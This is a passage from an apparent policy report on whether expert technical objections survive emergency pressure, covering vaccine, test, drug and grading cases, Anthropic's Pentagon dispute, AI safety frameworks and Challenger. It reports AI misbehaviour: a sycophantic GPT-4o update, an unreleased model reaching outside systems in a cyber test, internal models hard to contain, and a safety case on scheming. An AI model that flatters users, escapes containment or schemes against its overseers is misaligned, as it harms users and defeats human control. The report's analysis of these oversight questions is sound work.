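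Alexander kept his university post. That July, the FDA fired J. Anthony Morris, a flu researcher there who had said publicly that the vaccine was unnecessary and might be dangerous, citing insubordination. Morris had quarrelled with his superiors over flu vaccines for years, so it is hard to tell how much this dispute contributed to his firing. Sencer lost his job when a new administration took over in 1977.

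### The CDC's first Covid-19 test

Nobody is on public record as having objected to the CDC's first Covid-19 test kit, but a CDC scientist ran a final quality check on February 6, 2020, and the result suggested the kit could fail 33% of the time. NPR reported this in November 2020, citing the agency's internal review.

Officials in the laboratory knew of the result and released the kit anyway. It is unclear whether anyone reported the result to the FDA, which had authorized the test two days earlier. Laboratory specialists told NPR that such a result would normally have stopped a test from going out.

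State and local laboratories discovered the fault within days, when some virus-free samples tested positive. Because they checked the kit before using it on patients, the main harm was delay. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs, as CDC tests usually do, and had little contact with the laboratories using it. The FDA was therefore slow to realise how little testing those laboratories could do.

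CDC scientists later traced the false positives to contamination in one part of the kit and a design flaw in another. Late in February, the FDA let laboratories leave out the component causing most of the trouble. If officials had held the kit back on February 6 to look for the cause, they might have found this remedy sooner, although they could not have known that then. With no other authorized test in the country, a kit that worked two times in three may have looked much better to officials than none. They overlooked the option of sending the kit with a warning and telling the laboratories what to look for.

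As far as anyone knows, no objector's career was at risk. That is part of the problem, because a number on a laboratory form does not lead to a second meeting unless someone asks for one.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Rick Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS agency that funds the development of drugs and vaccines for emergencies. In March 2020, President Trump was promoting the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine as treatments for Covid-19. Bright objected to making them widely available because nobody had shown that they worked, and doctors already knew they could disturb heart rhythm.

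The evidence for them was very weak. The best-known study, from Marseille, was not randomised and compared 20 treated patients with 16 others. The researchers started with 26 treated patients but left six out of the analysis, including three who went to intensive care and one who died.

By Bright's account, senior HHS officials heard the objection and told him to set up a programme that would have let patients take the drugs without close supervision. He and his colleagues negotiated a narrower arrangement. On March 28, the FDA issued an EUA that covered only the use of donated supplies in hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. BARDA formally requested the EUA, and HHS later pointed out that Bright had made the request.

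The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. On June 5, the British RECOVERY trial had reported that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. In the final results, 27.0% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those who received only usual care. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results ruled out a large benefit. Doctors could also prescribe hydroxychloroquine through ordinary pharmacies throughout this period, so the authorization accounts for only part of its use.

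HHS removed Bright from BARDA in April and moved him to a narrower job at the National Institutes of Health. He filed a whistleblower complaint on May 5, calling the move retaliation for his resistance over the drugs and for other disputes, including one about masks. The administration denied it, and Trump called him a disgruntled employee. According to Bright's lawyers, the federal office that handles such complaints found reasonable grounds to suspect retaliation and asked HHS to reinstate him while it investigated. HHS did not reinstate him. Bright resigned in October 2020 and settled with the department the following year.

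Bright's objection partly succeeded. The compromise kept the stockpiled drugs in hospitals, where staff could monitor patients' hearts, but it also put his agency's name on a permission he thought unwise.

### England's exam grades

When the British government cancelled school exams in March 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm then fitted the ranking to the school's past results, adjusted for the current students' performance in previous exams.

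The regulator, Ofqual, was the first to object. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of Parliament that it had advised ministers to hold exams with students spaced apart, or else to delay them, and had offered calculated grades only as a third option. In April, the Royal Statistical Society proposed two independent experts for Ofqual's technical group. Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have restricted what they could say for five years, and the society refused. In July, Jon Coles, a former senior education official, warned the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, that the algorithm would get at most about 75% of grades right. Parliament's education committee, concerned about bias, asked Ofqual to publish the method before the results came out.

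With about 700,000 A-level grades to award, Coles's figure implied around 175,000 wrong ones. Ordinary exam grades are also inexact. Ofqual's research in 2018 had found that the chance of a student getting the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in one English subject. The algorithm's errors were harder to defend because they depended on the school's past results. An outstanding student at a school where nobody had recently won a top grade was unlikely to get one.

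Ministers and Ofqual went ahead, and students received their results on August 13. The algorithm lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers had proposed. It relied on teachers' estimates for very small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2.0 in comprehensives. Students protested in the streets, and on August 17 the government dropped the algorithm and let students keep their teachers' grades if these were higher.

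The reversal also led to the grade inflation that Ofqual had built the algorithm to prevent. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before.

The outside objectors lost nothing and gained some public credit. Inside the government, Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job within two weeks, while Williamson stayed in office for another year.

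### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

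Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was a technical objection. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He cited the company's training and testing of Claude and its knowledge of how the model fails. As the court summarises the emails, he gave no error rate for any weapon. The limit on surveillance was mainly about rights, although Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

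Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its terms already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations. It regarded the model as ready for those jobs but not for another. Michigan's researchers similarly judged the Epic score ready for some uses but not others.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers did not raise them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and compel it under the Defense Production Act to supply Claude without the limits.

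Amodei refused on February 26 and repeated an offer to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

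The Pentagon quickly found another supplier in OpenAI, which announced an agreement that same night, February 27. Hegseth's action removed one company's model but did not settle when any model is fit to control a weapon, and it is unclear what tests the replacements have passed for that purpose. US forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran, which began on February 28.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But Liang notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the decision. Parts of the government also kept working with the company. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The court also cites news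 reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using Anthropic's Mythos model around April.

### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful operations?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work when the order comes. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

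Officials pointed to several episodes. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

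This is a good reason to buy from another supplier. A hospital would not want a ventilator whose maker had to approve each patient by telephone. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, agreed that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. But a good reason to reject a supplier is not a reason for the government to stop other companies from dealing with it.

Lin also found little evidence of a technical threat. Michael's four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The two limits existed only in the contract. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it.

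Government lawyers replied that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect as it would inspect hardware, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). Two appeals judges took a similar view at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." If officials cannot predict or inspect a model, they have grounds to distrust its maker, but also to keep the model from firing weapons, the use Anthropic originally objected to.

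### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one. The decisions concern different laws, so both can stand.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 procurement power, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
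| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | Any person, whatever the motive |
| Why did officials act? | To punish the company for criticising them | Because it refused a contract term they thought essential |
| Did urgency justify acting before hearing the company? | No, the government had not shown any | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation and government-wide ban struck down | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

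The appeals court's decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers people who sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took the word to mean skilful control, with or without bad intent. Anthropic uses training to control what Claude will do, so its conduct met that definition. Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed, but this did not help its case, because the department would eventually need new versions and Anthropic would have shaped those too.

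The majority also found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case that Lin examined, the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. The majority held that balancing such risks is a job for the president and the secretary.

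Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had meant hidden, hostile acts. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) shares that worry. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in the outcome.

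Henderson's warning matters most for future technical objections. A supplier might find during testing that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers, and write a limit into the contract. Under the majority's reading, officials who consider that limit too restrictive may treat it as a security risk, even if the test result is correct and the supplier has hidden nothing. Some suppliers would then keep quiet about such faults, and the department would have neither the warning nor the limit.

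The war also affected the courts' timing. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". So the exclusion stayed in force for more than five months before the court decided whether it was lawful.

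On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains until the full court acts. Neither court decided whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

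### Why objections lose

Many objections never reach the person who decides. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that the silence in Ford's meeting was not unusual.

A few sentences from the person in charge can greatly affect whether people object. In an experiment that Barzallo Salazar and colleagues published in 2014, 55 medical students each assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon had encouraged some students, chosen at random, to speak up and had discouraged the others. During the operation, the surgeon gave a plainly wrong instruction, and 82% of the encouraged students challenged it, compared with 30% of the others. These percentages may not hold for officials in a crisis,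 who risk much more than students in a simulation.

Ford invited disagreement and got none. He asked late, when the plan already seemed settled, and anyone who objected would have had to do so in front of famous colleagues. Alexander had spoken earlier, in a smaller meeting, but his idea went no further because Sencer controlled the memo.

Time pressure also makes experts less accurate, which weakens both their objections and the decision. ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) asked 42 hospital doctors in training to diagnose eight written cases. The group told it was running behind schedule scored 0.33 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect set of diagnoses, and the other group scored 0.51. An official who gives a specialist an hour to review a system may therefore get a less accurate review.

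People often follow advice from software even when their own evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with dials that were always correct. Some students also had a computer that usually told them when to act. These students noticed 59% of the events the computer failed to report, while students without a computer noticed 97%. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the dials contradicted it.

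Experience gives only partial protection. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a set of breast X-rays, each with a rating that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

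Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch a new tool's mistakes should expect them to miss many.

The direct evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI, sometimes under time pressure. In 7% of cases, wrong advice from the AI led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The AI improved their estimates overall.

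Following an imperfect tool can be sensible. Goddard and colleagues (2014) had 26 British family doctors choose prescriptions in 20 invented cases, then showed them computer advice that was wrong in six of the cases. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50% to 58%. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. Someone who objected to the tool by citing only the 5.2% would have described the harm accurately but been wrong to conclude that the doctors would do better without it.

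These experiments concern people who use a tool. For the ministers or generals who approve one, a change in the burden of proof probably matters more. Developers normally have to show that a system works, but in a crisis officials tend to ask objectors to show that it will fail, as managers did with the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Objectors rarely can, because the missing tests are the reason they object. Bright could say that nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine worked, but he could not prove that it didn't until the RECOVERY trial reported its results in June.

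Objectors also ask for something that is hard to grant. Accepting Coles's warning in July would have left Williamson with no grades to issue in August and no time to hold exams. In March, when Ofqual gave its first advice, ministers still had other choices. Objections have the best chance when they come early and offer an alternative. Bright got use of the drugs limited to hospitals this way, but Alexander also offered an alternative and failed.

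### How often are objectors right?

These cases cannot show how often dissenters are right, because people usually investigate decisions that went wrong. If a pandemic had arrived in the winter of 1976, few people would remember Alexander, and some of them would remember him for wanting to keep the vaccine in storage.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that experts raise 1,000 objections during a series of emergencies, and that 200 of them are correct. Officials override 700, including 140 of the correct ones and 560 of the mistaken ones. Journalists and inquiries write up half of the cases where a correct objection was overruled, since something went wrong, but only 1% of the others:

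Recorded cases with a correct objector = 140 × 0.5 = 70

Recorded cases with a mistaken objector = 560 × 0.01 ≈ 6

In an invented example, only 20% of all objectors were right, but about 92% of those in the published record were. The record would overstate how often objectors were right whenever people wrote up those cases much more often than cases where objectors were wrong.

Objections are sometimes mistaken. At the end of 2020, the British government extended the gap between the first and second doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine from three weeks to as many as 12, so that more people could have a first dose quickly. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech objected that they had no data showing that one dose protected people beyond 21 days. They were correct about the evidence, but the government overrode them. A later study of 175 people over 80 found that peak antibody levels were about 3.5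 times as high with the longer gap. The study didn't measure lives saved, but the change does not seem to have done the harm that critics feared. The episode is well known only because the companies objected in public.

Successful objections are documented even less often. If a specialist says a model is not ready and the manager agrees, the model is not deployed, nothing fails, and usually nobody writes a report. Michigan's decision not to use the Epic score as a basis for sending patients to a field hospital became public partly because a reporter asked. The FDA's insistence on stricter criteria for Covid-19 vaccines in autumn 2020 is a rare example of an objection that succeeded publicly.

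The same problem affects beliefs about what happens to objectors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large corporate frauds in the United States and found that 82% of the employees who exposed them and gave their names had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. This gives employees good reason to be afraid, but the figure covers people who went public about serious wrongdoing and leaves out anyone who raised a doubt at a meeting and went back to work.

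A better estimate would require an agency to record each objection when someone raises it, including what harm that person expects and by when. Someone would then have to check every objection, even the forgotten ones.

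## Do AI companies' own safety rules hold in an emergency?

Staff at an AI company can cite the company's written safety rules when they object to a release, which Russell Alexander could not do in 1976. But the leading companies' rules also include provisions for loosening them, and the companies mostly leave the decision to their own executives.

AI companies set out their safety rules in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which they promise to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards before releasing any model that has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

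OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level is dangerous even before release, for example because it can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate.

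The emergency these companies had in mind was a rival building dangerous AI without precautions, rather than a pandemic or a war.

### Anthropic's shrinking promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The policy allowed for loosening these rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would first consult governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. A footnote added that a danger from Anthropic's models would not become acceptable because other companies' models posed it too.

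The second version of the policy, from May 2025, widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to admit how high the overall risk was and to press the US government to regulate, but dropped its earlier promise to consult governments first.

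On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It kept its existing protections, including those against helping people make biological weapons, and turned many of its stricter future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, promises to delay development and release in two situations:

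- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic has not promised to wait in a close race against a careless rival, so its promise covers only the situations where waiting would hurt it least. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

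Anthropic's current policy has no emergency clause, but adding one would change little because the company can already release a model whose risks it considers high if it explains why the benefits justify them. For example, it could argue that hospitals under cyberattack need the model immediately.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced its own exception in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections. Under its own conditions, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

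OpenAI described its fast-track review in 2023 as a way for its safety advisers to respond urgently when they discover a new danger. The process does not speed up the release of AI systems.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a looser provision. The company said it might not follow its own protocols if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It did not say how careless a rival would have to be, or what it would do before relaxing its rules.

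| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, who can reject the safety advisers' recommendation | An internal governance body |
| Who else can block a release? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision | The board's safety committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release | Nobody named |
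| Is the public told? | Yes, in a redacted risk report every three to six months | Yes, OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment | Not necessarily, but the company aims to tell governments about serious risks |

Anthropic's trust is an external body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust and the board share a veto over releases justified on the grounds that others are already taking the same risk, which is the argument a company is most likely to use in a race. But the veto applies only if executives admit that this argument influenced their decision. If they justify a release by its benefits instead, they can approve it themselves and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

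### Why each exception looks small

Suppose that a reckless company's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that four careful companies' models each have a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.999⁴) ≈ 10.4%

Each careful company then loosens its safeguards to keep up, so that its own risk rises to 1%:

1 − (0.9 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 13.5%

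Each company has added only about 0.8 percentage points of risk and is still ten times as safe as the reckless company. Each could argue that its adjustment made no meaningful difference, but together they have raised the total risk by nearly a third.

The same figures also support Anthropic's case for dropping its promise. If one of the careful companies had stopped work, the total would have fallen by only 0.1 points. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone loses its ability to do safety research, and that the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. Whether the benefit of continuing outweighs the added risk depends on how much Anthropic's safety research makes other companies' models safer, which nobody has measured.

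Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also accept its argument that the old rules discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards. Their main worries are that the new system relies on the company to judge itself, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

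Others were more critical. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision.

### What companies have done under pressure

OpenAI has the best-documented cases of hurried testing. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, The Decoder cited further reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the framework it issued that month, the company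 said it would combine automated tests with periodic deeper ones to keep up with more frequent releases. Automation can save time without making the testing worse, but only if the deeper tests happen often enough to catch what the automated ones miss.

That April, OpenAI also overrode some expert testers who said that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. Trials with users had gone well, and the company released it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that releasing it had been the wrong decision. Competition may not have been the reason for the release. The update was easy to withdraw because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

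The strongest evidence that a company will stop comes from August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned training run, which used reinforcement learning, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cyber test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). OpenAI also tightened its controls and began rewriting its safety framework. The pause was costly and came while OpenAI was racing its competitors. But it came after the model had escaped, and a safety framework is meant to stop work before that happens. It is unclear whether the new framework will still include the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

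Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of its policy. One set of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic dropped a safety requirement just as it was about to matter. On February 10, 2026, it said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Had the model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that the risks were under control. But it admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published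 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid the work, but its policy no longer required it.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

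"Many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff, and the report does not show that executives overruled anyone. It does show that the frameworks would have to cover models used inside the company, because a model that helps write its successor's code can do harm even if no customer ever uses it.

Anthropic's policy gives staff some ways to raise concerns. At least 200 employees receive each unredacted risk report. The company passes internal criticism of it to the board and the trust, so an executive cannot leave out an objection the way David Sencer left out Alexander's. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously. But if everyone followed the procedure and an employee still thinks a model is too dangerous, the employee has no violation to report.

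### What outside reviewers can find

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. Tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

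Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised its clarity but found serious gaps:

- It did not define "severe harm".
- It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It gave no date or warning sign at which the conclusion would stop being valid, although developers were working to improve some of the abilities it assumed the model lacked.
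- It assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, and offered little evidence for this.

The reviewers answered the last point by citing the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code. Neither accident required stealth. A model with access to an important system might also do great damage through one bad change that nobody checked.

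None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe. The reviewers had little contact with the company and saw only what it had published, so the company may have had better answers internally. The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to release the model or was only research.

The six reviewers each worked for about 13 days. Working full time, they might have finished in under three weeks, so a company in a hurry could still get such a review if it had chosen the reviewers in advance. Anthropic requires one when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. It asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days but does not promise to wait for their comments.

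### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, or at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

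In an emergency, these laws make companies report sooner, but they don't let the state stop a release. California also allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen its rules on the first day of a crisis and tell the public a month later.

The promises that the state can enforce may also differ from the better-known ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Practices that go beyond the law are left to its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Breaking a voluntary promise is therefore not necessarily illegal.

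SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team may not qualify for the protection, even if they were the first to notice the danger. The law also doesn't require the company to act on an employee's objection, so it could still release the model.

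Illinois will go further in 2028, when it becomes the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit would come too late to change most emergency decisions, but it could discourage bad ones if executives know that an outside auditor will later ask why they set a rule aside.

### Proposals to let the government block a model

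Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator that could block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. None is law, and all three would leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast models' abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

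A regulator that can block a model will also face requests to let one through. It is unclear how any of the three would respond if a company or another government department wanted to release a model early to counter a wave of attacks. If the regulator could waive its own tests, a decision to do so would raise the same problems as the FDA's emergency authorizations. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could help, because they would already know the model when the request arrived.

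*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which is ample time for a review like the one of Gemini. The wait need not stop a company from giving the finished model to hospitals or software makers who need it for defence, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

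David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new ones, and leading companies gain if the law slows their competitors. But a wait triggered by much stronger models would first delay the companies that build them, including Anthropic. Whether the rule favoured the leaders would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold and who chose the evaluators.

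Companies would have trouble agreeing among themselves to wait. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. A law requiring companies to wait would remove much of that difficulty within the United States, but a developer abroad could ignore it. American companies could then ask Congress for the same exception they have already written into their own rules.

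## Which arrangements keep a technical veto in force under urgency?

A hospital or utility needs several arrangements at once, because any one of them can fail under pressure. The most important is giving a specialist outside the project the power to delay a system's deployment for a short, fixed time. Only a named official should be able to override the specialist, and only in writing.

### An independent technical authority

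On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and cold rubber takes longer to close a gap. On the earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, at 53°F, hot gas had got past a seal. The forecast for the morning was below freezing.

NASA's managers disliked the advice from Thiokol, its contractor, not to launch Challenger. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so for the moment Thiokol had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. A senior vice president then told the head of engineering,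 Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

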